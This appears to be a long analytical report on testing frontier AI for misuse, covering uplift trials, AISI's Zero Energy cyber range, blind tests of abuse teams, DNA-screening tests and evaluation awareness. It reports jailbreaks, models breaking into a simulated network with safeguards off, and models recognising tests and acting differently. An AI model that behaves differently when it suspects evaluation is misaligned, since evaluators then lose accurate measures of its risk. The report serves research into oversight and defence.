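Evidence from victims can help, since it doesn't depend on the developer's monitoring. Suppose incident responders find 40 break-ins in which the attacker used Tarnwick's model, and Tarnwick had already flagged 10 of the accounts involved. Tarnwick would seem to catch about a quarter of such attackers. If it had flagged 200 attackers in total, the true total might be around 800. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second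 catch.

The estimate would be rough. Tarnwick and the victims are both more likely to notice careless attackers, which would make 800 too low. Tarnwick may also ban some attackers before they reach a victim, which would make 800 too high. Responders often can't tell which model an attacker used, either. But even if the total were wrong, the provider could base scenarios on the 30 attackers Tarnwick missed.

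The newest models are likely to have the fewest recorded cases of misuse. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and pointed to the safeguards that limit their use for harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have had little time to learn how to use the models, or some may have used them without being caught. A provider would have to base its scenarios for Fable on what people did with weaker models and guess what they would try with a stronger one.

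## Which dangers does scoping from known threats miss?

Scoping from known threats tends to miss harms that nobody has caused yet, including some of the worst that a model could enable. A threat intelligence provider has to guess how people will misuse a stronger model. For fraud or hacking, it can at least start from real criminals, but for a biological attack planned with AI, there may be no real case to start from.

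This matters most for capability evaluations. A bank test covers what particular attackers might do to one institution, but an evaluator wants to know the most a model could do for anyone, preferably before anyone has used it to cause harm.

A record with no attacks is weak evidence that the danger is small. Suppose attacks of some kind happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when rt is about 3. After three years without an attack, an analyst can therefore rule out only rates above about one a year, at 95% confidence. Much rarer attacks could still do more harm than common crimes. An attack that came once in fifty years and killed a million people would kill 20,000 people a year on average, but any three-year period would have a 94% chance of passing without one.

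Even a long record of incidents lags behind what current models can do. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten the earlier projections. Over a year, the November estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times and the February estimate about 5.9 times. A scenario writer planning a year ahead with the November figure would therefore have prepared for a model that could handle tasks only about half as long as the February figure implies.

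### Invented attackers and a real laboratory

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had no suitable cases to copy, so they invented their attackers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the project's final results, following preliminary findings published in 2023. Small teams of experts played malicious actors in fictional scenarios and planned biological attacks. Some teams had a language model as well as the internet, while the comparison teams had only the internet. Judges then scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale.

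Plans from the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those from the comparison teams, according to AI CERTs, a certification company, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the two models scored 0.12 points above the comparison teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 below. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

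Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was on each team, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The average may also be the wrong measure, because one good plan is enough for a catastrophe. A team that specialised in jailbreaks scored highest. That could be luck, since one team had to score highest, but it is a reason to test skilled users of AI as well as typical ones.

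RAND's result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested are several generations old. The study also tested only planning, which isn't enough to grow a virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group.

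The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they produced was harmless. They received no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

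Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

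So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial still provides evidence that a benchmark can't. The models gave useful step-by-step advice on growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored far above OpenAI's estimate of strong expert performance on written questions about virology experiments. The trial is a reason to be cautious about using such a score to infer what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

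But the trial covers only one kind of attacker, a beginner working alone with the models of mid-2025. It provides little evidence about a trained biologist or someone who hands the difficult analysis to a newer AI agent. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Choosing one kind of attacker made the experiment possible and its result easy to interpret, but it left out most potential attackers.

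Tests at a computer can cover more subjects than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to work that needs programming. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the rest. Such tests can show which subjects are worth a laboratory trial, but they leave out the manual work at which so many people failed in the laboratory.

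### The Zero Energy test

Testers can copy thousands of past hacking incidents, but these would have been a poor guide to the result that AISI published on 1 December 2026 for Zero Energy. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks, and it imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design.

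Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Each model began on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. AISI gave the model no guidance beyond its goal, which was to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief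 executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions of the test, most of which favoured the models:

| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Shows what the models can do, not what a customer can get from them |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but neither people nor AI responded to an intrusion | Easier than a network with a security team |
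| A router mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines | Easier than AISI intended, and leaves that first stage untested |
| A Windows feature that helps to protect passwords was off, and the security updates dated from before September 2026 | Probably easier than a fully protected and updated network |
| The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems | Unclear, because real networks have other defences but also more ways in |
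| No human helped the models | Harder than for a model with a skilled attacker steering it |

The router mistake amounts to an accidental leg-up, so the test didn't show that the models could have got in from outside.

Even with these conditions, the result shows the problem with relying on past incidents. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and less than two weeks later the NCSC was still seeing attackers exploit only known weaknesses. Both findings can be true, because the NCSC described what attackers had done and AISI measured what a model could do. A scenario writer who followed the NCSC's evidence closely would have had no reason to test whether a model could do original security research.

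The jump from no successes to no failures looks more sudden than the underlying improvement probably was. Suppose an attack has 20 steps that must all work on the first attempt. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish the attack about 1% of the time, while one that completes each step 99% of the time will finish it about 82% of the time. A test that records only whether the whole attack succeeded can therefore give little warning before a model becomes seriously dangerous.

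AISI's earlier results fit this pattern. On its older and weaker range, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never finished. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. Counting only completed attacks would have missed how close Opus 4.6 was.

Tests at several levels of difficulty also give earlier warning, whereas a realistic scenario gives poor warning if it is the only test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The improvement was large, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had some success and GPT-6 Astra still failed often.

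### Why testers turn the safeguards off

AISI disables the developer's cyber classifiers, which filter for harmful hacking requests, to measure the most a model can do. It describes this as common practice in frontier AI evaluations. Under TIBER, by contrast, a bank can't switch off its security controls to give the testers a leg-up. These approaches conflict only if the two tests have the same purpose.

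The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for capability evaluations, because a refusal can look like inability. The Forum reasons that even attackers with few resources may get around the standard safeguards with a jailbreak or some basic extra training. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests that this worry is realistic.

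Criminals may also get a model's capabilities without its safeguards, if someone steals the model or another company releases a similar one that anyone can download. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, open models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and AISI has since measured narrower gaps in hacking ability. It cautions that these gaps don't predict whether open models will match the frontier's most recent jumps. Still, testing today's best model without safeguards gives defenders a rough idea of what criminals might be able to run on their own computers fairly soon.

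A test without safeguards still doesn't measure protection. Suppose Tarnwick's model completes a simulated break-in in 18 of 20 runs without safeguards and in one of 20 with them. The 18 successes show how much depends on the safeguards. The single success is evidence of how well they work, but only against the methods the testers tried. If Tarnwick ran only the test with safeguards, it couldn't tell a weak model from a well-guarded one or know what a new jailbreak might unlock. It would learn nothing about its filters or reviewers from the other test alone.

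AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes the same distinction in its abstract, which states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. News coverage of the "hardest test" can easily omit that caveat. AISI studies safeguards separately and published principles for evaluating them in February 2025.

Zero Energy also has no defenders, and the argument for turning off the model's safeguards doesn't justify leaving them out. An attacker who gets past OpenAI's safeguards still faces the victim's security staff. To estimate likely harm, evaluators would keep the safeguards off and add people who respond to alarms. Defenders might change the result considerably, since the AI-enabled attacks that the NCSC sees are noisy.

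### Making room for attacks nobody has seen

TIBER already allows for such attacks through scenario-X, which makes up at most a third of a test. That share is sensible for a bank, whose most likely attackers are established criminals, but small for a new model, which may have improved at hacking, virology and persuasion all at once.

Analysts can also write forward-looking profiles. RAND's fictional scenarios were an early example. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026) describes AI systems that could automate cyber campaigns lasting months, and argues that they could arrive within years, sooner than many defenders are prepared for. The median runs in Zero Energy took hours or at most a couple of days, so it doesn't show that such systems exist. But a tester with this profile in March would have had a reason to look for long, independent attacks before criminals carried them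 out.

Nothing stops the writer of such a profile from inventing an attacker who is implausibly capable or implausibly harmless. But part of the profile can rest on evidence, because people's motives and budgets probably change more slowly than their tools. An analyst could keep a real group's aims, money and patience fixed, and change only what the AI does for it. Critics could then argue about one assumption at a time.

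OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability depends only on what a model can do, so OpenAI can apply it without specifying an attacker or waiting for someone to misuse the model. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it scaled up testing of its safeguards.

The most convincing reply is to use broad capability tests first and threat-led tests afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum describes such a sequence, though it says real assessments are often less orderly. Developers begin by comparing a new model with earlier ones on standard benchmarks, which takes days. If the model has improved enough to cause concern, they test whether it can overcome particular bottlenecks, much as DeepMind did for hacking. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Finally, they may simulate a large part of an attack,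 for example by giving novices a laboratory task with and without the model.

In this order, evaluators decide what to look for without relying on known threats, then use those threats to judge whether a new ability would be useful to a real attacker. Known threats also help evaluators decide how hard to push the model, since the Forum recommends matching the effort to what relevant attackers could realistically achieve. A state agency could spend months getting the most out of a model, while a lone beginner would probably rely on a published jailbreak.

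Broad tests also miss some dangers. The experts may pick the wrong bottleneck to test, and a model could then fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way. Evaluators usually test one model at a time, but an attacker could use one for ideas and another for the details. A broad search depends less on past incidents, but somebody still has to think of each test, so it can't cover a danger that nobody has imagined.

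A limit of one speculative scenario in three is therefore wrong for capability evaluations. For a danger like a biological attack, it would push evaluators towards the cases that happen to have a record. A better rule would require evidence that the model has, or is close to having, the ability a speculative scenario depends on, and would let the number of these scenarios depend on how many such abilities the broad tests find. A model only slightly better than its predecessor might need none, while one like Astra might need several.

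The limit is easier to defend for misuse red teaming, because most people who misuse a model will probably commit ordinary crimes, and a test of the safeguards should reflect that. It would still be better to treat one in three as a starting point and let the test manager approve more when a new model can do something that no known attacker has had help with before.

The case for a limit also depends on how much time and money a speculative test takes. In a bank, every far-fetched scenario takes weeks of the testers' time. Once a cyber range exists, another attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $168, so evaluators can afford to try many unlikely attacks. They still have to choose the attacker carefully for a laboratory trial that involves 153 people over eight weeks.

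## Can an AI company's defenders be tested without warning?

A laboratory trial or a cyber range can show what a model helps people do, but not whether its developer would notice a customer doing it. Testing this requires someone to misuse the service while the people guarding it believe the misuse is real. An AI company could test its human staff this way, much as a bank does. The main obstacle is the usual terms of AI testing, under which those staff are often told who the testers are or the testers' activity is kept out of the logs.

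### Who the defenders are

At an AI company, the blue team is everyone outside the control team who helps to spot or stop misuse. Much of their work depends on software. Anthropic, describing its safeguards for the 2026 US midterm elections, says that automated classifiers look for signs of violations and that a threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. A warning would affect the people and the software differently:

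| Defence | Work | Likely effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Automated filters | Block or flag single requests | None, unless staff adjust them before the test |
| Account monitoring | Flags patterns over days or weeks, such as a sudden change in how a customer uses a key | None, unless staff adjust it |
| Abuse investigators | Read flagged activity, ban accounts, and connect accounts that the same people run | Large |
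| Incident responders | Deal with stolen keys and break-ins, and decide whom to alert | Large |

The exception for software matters because an engineer who hears about a coming hacking test can make the alarms more sensitive beforehand and undo the change afterward. Keeping the staff unaware also doesn't stop the model itself from noticing a test.

Testers can measure automated detection without deceiving anyone. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AI models attacked a staging copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI's security staff helped run the exercise, so it couldn't show whether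 they would have acted on those alerts on an ordinary day.

### What a count of harmful answers leaves out

Misuse tests commonly report how often the testers got harmful help. Suppose two developers each let through five harmful answers in a thousand attempts, but one bans the tester on the second day and the other never notices. A real attacker would get far more harmful help from the second developer, despite the identical test results.

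Tarnwick, the invented developer, could learn the difference from its activist scenario. The tester starts on day 1 with a key to an ordinary-looking account. On day 4 a filter flags three requests. On day 6 a reviewer closes the alert because she thinks the customer is testing its own systems. A colleague reopens the alert on day 11 and suspends the key. The tester resumes on day 12 with a new key, which Tarnwick suspends on day 20 without connecting it to the old one.

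Tarnwick took three days to detect the campaign if the filter's flag counts as detection, and ten days if only a decision to act counts. The control team has to choose between these definitions before the test, or the company will be tempted to pick the more flattering one afterwards.

The alert on day 4 reached a reviewer, but she didn't pass it on. Whether that was a mistake depends on what she could see. If her screen showed only three requests, the fix is to show reviewers more of an account's history. If it showed the whole campaign, reviewers may need better training.

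The ban delayed the attacker by one day. An effective ban would force the attacker to spend much more time or money getting back in. A test has to continue after the first suspension to show whether a ban does this and whether investigators can tell that two accounts belong to the same campaign. If Tarnwick's staff had made that connection, they might have caught the new key within hours, and they could have warned other developers about the attacker.

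Outsiders can rarely tell on their own what stopped an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a closed system blocks a request, researchers often can't tell whether a filter caught it, the model declined, or the user interface cut off the response. As in a bank test, the attackers' and defenders' logs are most useful when compared.

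### Why ordinary testing isn't blind

Outside evaluators generally work with the developer's knowledge and help. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for a version of the model without refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular technical discussions with the developer before and during testing, all of which would ruin a blind test. It also suggests "non-logging guarantees", under which the developer agrees not to record what the evaluators do.

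These requests suit a capability evaluation, and AISI has good reasons to want the promise about logs. Without it, a developer could study AISI's questions and, deliberately or not, prepare its next model for them. Some questions also draw on sensitive information about how to cause harm, which AISI would rather not leave on a company's servers.

But a promise not to log also deprives the defenders' tools of the data they need. Account monitoring relies on records of past activity, and an investigator can't connect two campaigns if the company kept no record of either. If AISI extracted harmful help for a month under such an agreement and nobody intervened, that would not show that the developer's monitoring was poor.

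Testing from accounts the abuse team knows about causes a similar problem, even when logging continues. If the team has a list of the testers' accounts, it will ignore the alarms they trigger. If it has no list but knows that testers are at work this week, it may examine all activity more closely than usual.

The simplest solution is to test the model's capabilities and the company's defenders separately. Capability evaluations can keep their logging agreements, since they aren't meant to measure the defenders. A blind misuse test needs ordinary accounts and logs, but less has to be kept from the company, because it is supposed to study the attack afterwards. The contract could still bar the company from training models on the testers' activity or building filters around their exact wording. For biological scenarios, the records could be dangerous, so the testers and the control team would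 have to agree in advance who may read them.

Developers' programmes for outside testers mostly involve this kind of cooperation. For example, Anthropic's safeguards team tests the company's policies with outside experts, so the people running these tests include some whom a blind test would have to deceive. Anthropic also pays people to find flaws through private bug bounty programmes.

It isn't clear from public information whether any developer has let outsiders test its safeguard staff without warning. A company would have good reason to keep the results private, as banks do, so a shortage of published cases wouldn't mean that no one runs such tests.

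AI companies' defenders are sometimes tested without anyone planning it. Longpre and colleagues report that companies suspended the accounts of people doing good-faith safety research, without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Staff or automated systems at those companies had noticed accounts that nobody had marked as tests. These cases don't give a detection rate, because the researchers were studying the models and not the companies' response. They do show that defenders can stop useful work along with misuse.

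### Which way in: the 2026 election test

An unannounced test can still miss the safeguards if it uses a route they don't cover. This became a point of dispute shortly before the 2026 US midterms, after the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a study of how seven AI services answered voters' questions.

The study had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in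 ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to reach the model (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar.

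These statements don't settle the matter, because the comparison was internal and Anthropic said only that safeguards *may* have been missing. But the objection is plausible, because developers protect different routes differently. An older Anthropic page lists changes to Claude's instructions on the website and audits of customers' API use as separate measures. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the company also recently changed the website's default instructions to improve Claude's answers to people who ask for advice on whom or what to vote for. That change wasn't aimed at questions about deadlines, but it also suggests that Claude can behave differently on the website and through the API.

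Web search could be another difference. In Anthropic's own election tests, two earlier Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. A model that can't search may give last year's deadline. If a tester's program doesn't offer search, the tester will learn little from it about a website that does.

The same argument came up in 2024, when about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through their developer interfaces. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that answers from these interfaces can differ from those of the public chatbots. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta dismissed the findings for that reason.

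A tester should therefore use the same route as the person being imitated. Most voters use a website or an app, so Anthropic's objection would be serious if the difference proved large. The objection would be weak in a hacking test, because the activist in the real case used stolen API keys, and weaker protection there would suit an attacker. When it is unclear which route matters, testers can put the same questions through both on the same day and publish the results separately.

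The election study measured the accuracy of answers. It didn't test the abuse investigators, because a question about where to vote gives them nothing to detect.

### A covert test of DNA suppliers

Biosecurity offers a clearer example of outsiders testing companies' defences without warning. *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024), testimony given to a US Senate committee in July 2024, describes a test by Esvelt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With the FBI's approval, the team ordered fragments of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 companies that make DNA to order. The buyer used a pseudonym and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, but 36 of the companies shipped the fragments.

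The purchases were legal because US law controlled the complete virus but not these fragments. Suppliers were supposed to screen orders voluntarily. The test covered practices in October 2023, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*.

*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) later gave a fuller account. Of the 36 companies that shipped, one asked for proof that somebody had authorised the research, but it did so because of another dangerous sequence in the order. It sent the influenza fragments without comment. Some weeks later, after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the suppliers, the team placed new orders with eight American companies, and all eight shipped.

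As Edison and colleagues acknowledge, the count of shipments doesn't show, for most suppliers, whether screening failed or the company detected the sequences and shipped anyway. Several companies said afterwards that they had detected them but sent the fragments because they were legal and individually harmless. Some added that they would lose customers to less careful rivals if they demanded authorisation. This is an important weakness because the remedies differ. Suppliers need better software if theirs missed the order, but a change in the law may be needed for those that noticed and shipped.

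An AI company's records could be ambiguous in the same way. If an account stays open for a month, testers outside the company can't tell whether the investigators missed it or left it open to learn more about the attacker.

Critics had questioned Esvelt's wider warnings before the test. In Undark's *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen argued that far fewer people have the necessary skills than he suggested, and the biosecurity expert Milton Leitenberg called the danger "unbelievably exaggerated". They were disputing how likely an attack is, which doesn't affect the finding that 36 companies shipped, and Rasmussen supported screening DNA orders. Esvelt belongs to the team behind SecureDNA, a free screening system of the kind the 2026 paper recommends, so he has an interest in showing that existing screening fails. However, anyone can check the argument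 against the number of shipments.

The team privately told suppliers about the results and waited more than 90 days before publishing, as is normal when disclosing software flaws. AI testers could do the same.

Later tests of the DNA synthesis industry involve the companies more closely. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from EBRC, an American research consortium for engineering biology, describes a project planned for 2024 and 2025. The project would place orders that vary in customer and sequence, under a framework that suppliers and law enforcement helped to develop. EBRC (2025) has since asked the US government to support such tests by trusted third parties.

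As a compromise, an AI developer could tell all its investigators that some accounts are tests, without saying which accounts or when. The tests would lose some surprise, and the investigators might become more alert all year round. That alertness would distort the result of a one-off test, but in a continuous programme it would be a real improvement in the defences.

### How many attacks would be enough?

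The DNA test produced a fairly clear result because nearly every provider shipped the order. An AI developer's results are likely to be less one-sided, and a few simulated attacks leave a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose testers run 20 independent campaigns against Tarnwick, and its staff detect 14. The detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If Tarnwick's true detection rate were 46%, it would still have a 2.5% chance of detecting 14 or more of the 20 campaigns, and if the rate were 88%, it would have a 2.5% chance of detecting 14 or fewer. So the test can't distinguish a company that misses about half of its attackers from one that misses about one in eight.

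If Tarnwick catches all 20 campaigns, it could still be missing up to about one in seven campaigns overall, using a one-sided 95% bound. If it misses a share m of campaigns, its chance of catching all 20 is (1 − m)^20, which falls to 5% when m is about 14%.

| Campaigns, all detected | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

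A TIBER test has at least three scenarios, so the top row is the closest to current practice in banks. A developer that detects all three campaigns learns very little about its detection rate, and shouldn't advertise that rate as 100%. Three campaigns can still be worth running, because a single missed one exposes a specific fault that the developer can fix without a precise estimate of its detection rate.

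These calculations assume that the campaigns are independent, which is hard to achieve. If one team runs all 20 from the same computers, with the same habits and payment cards, investigators who find one may find the rest. If the 20 campaigns form four groups of five that are caught or missed together, catching all 20 is like catching four out of four, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. Independence also conflicts with testing whether investigators can connect accounts, since that requires accounts with something in common. The testers could link accounts within each campaign and keep the campaigns separate.

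Undetected campaigns also make detection time harder to measure. If the test lasts 30 days and Tarnwick never notices six of the 20 campaigns, those six have no detection time, and averaging the other 14 would make the company look too fast. The median is safer. If Tarnwick caught ten campaigns by day 9 and the eleventh on day 10, half of the 20 lasted at least ten days, no matter how long the missed ones would have continued.

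A company could also improve its score by banning every account that looked slightly odd. Imagine that Tarnwick has a million accounts, 500 of which belong to attackers. If it catches 70% of the attackers and wrongly bans one honest customer in a thousand, it bans 350 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Testers could include some honest accounts that resemble attackers' accounts, such as one a security firm uses to check its own network. A few of these would reveal a serious problem with wrongful bans, but not an error rate of one in a thousand. Somebody would have to review a large sample of the company's ordinary bans to detect a rate that low.

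### Permission to attack

Someone other than the defenders has to authorize a blind test. In a bank test, the control team does this on the bank's behalf. An AI company's control team could do the same in writing, and exempt the testers from the terms of service that they will break. If the test passes through another company's cloud service or uses its payment system, that company would have to agree too.

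Independent researchers who act without the developer's permission are in a weaker position. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. Other researchers told them that this pushed people towards safer topics and led some to share their findings only with friends. Under the US Justice Department's 2022 guidelines, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still close their accounts. The guidelines also define that research as work on security flaws, so it is less clear that they cover someone who gets a chatbot to explain a crime.

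Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise researchers legal protection against lawsuits and technical protection against account suspension. The legal protection is compatible with a blind test, but the technical protection can prevent one, because if the abuse team may not suspend a researcher's account, the researcher can't learn whether the team would have done so.

They suggest two ways to provide the technical protection. A trusted university or nonprofit could authorise accounts in advance, or the company could let researchers appeal after a suspension. With appeals, the defenders can act normally because they learn about the research only after they have responded. Advance authorisation could also work if the outside body kept the list of accounts to itself until the test was over.

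A public authority could also approve a test without the company's knowledge, as in the DNA test. This prevents the company from preparing or choosing an easy scenario, but it also leaves nobody there who can stop a false alarm from spreading. That risk was tolerable in the DNA test because a supplier's worst likely response was to refuse an order or call law enforcement, which already knew about the test. An AI company that believed it was under attack might cut off real customers or warn its competitors, so at least one person there should probably know.

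### Models without a central defender

None of this works for an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. When people run it on their own computers, the developer has no accounts to ban, no logs to search and no investigators who could notice a campaign, so there is no monitoring to test blind. Users can also remove the filters, and often the trained refusals.

Some people use open models through a hosting company, which has accounts and could keep logs. Testers could approach such a company in the same way as Tarnwick. But a good result would cover only the customers who stayed with that host, and a banned attacker could move to another host or a private machine.

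The remaining defenders are further down the chain, such as the bank analyst who notices a strange login or the DNA supplier who asks why a desk-based charity wants pieces of a virus. Their defences don't depend on which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one. Edison and colleagues write that developers of AI tools for biological design explicitly assume that better protections against misuse will be in place. But in the 2023 test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the order. A developer deciding whether to release an open model with dangerous biological abilities would therefore learn more from an up-to-date blind test of those suppliers than from a test of its own staff.

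## What if the model notices that it is being tested?

A bank's analysts usually learn about a test only if somebody tells them, but a model can detect one from the material it receives. Even if only one person at Tarnwick knows about a test, the model still processes everything the testers send it. An invented company with five employees, or a task that ends in a hidden string of letters, may be enough to reveal the test. Secrecy can hide a test from the staff but not from the model, and a blind test of an AI service has to be hidden from both.

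*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, meaning ordinary use. This definition does not cover whether a model considers, without being prompted, that it might be in a test, or whether it then acts differently.

### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Li and colleagues report that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

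Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and chose the questions that worked best for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and each company's newest model beat its older ones. The transcripts and questions had changed since 2025, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The team also found that judge models from every company tended to rate Claude's real conversations as more natural than those of other models, so scores from the usual method partly depend on whose conversations the researchers collected.

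Asking a model whether it is being tested shows only whether it can tell when prompted. To find out whether it suspects a test without being asked, researchers read its written reasoning and answers. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, the model voiced fewer suspicions than its predecessor, but Anthropic's other analysis suggested that it could often recognise tests without mentioning it.

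Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there instead for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of six models. This shows that the activity contains the information needed to distinguish them, but not that the models use it.

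Anthropic also tried to measure whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used its awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge model scored how closely any sign of awareness was connected to a choice the model made. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The model may have become more careful, less careful, or only slightly different.

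### When awareness distorts a result

If a model recognised every test but behaved the same anyway, the test results would still be accurate. The error in the results depends on how much more often the model suspects it is being tested during tests than during ordinary use, and on how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

Suppose Tarnwick's model suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, and gives harmful help in 2% of attempts when it is suspicious and 10% when it isn't. Testers would then get harmful help 3.6% of the time, while real attackers would get it 9.2% of the time. The gap of 5.6 percentage points is the 70-point difference in how often the model is suspicious multiplied by the 8-point difference in how often it gives harmful help, so there would be no gap if either difference were zero.

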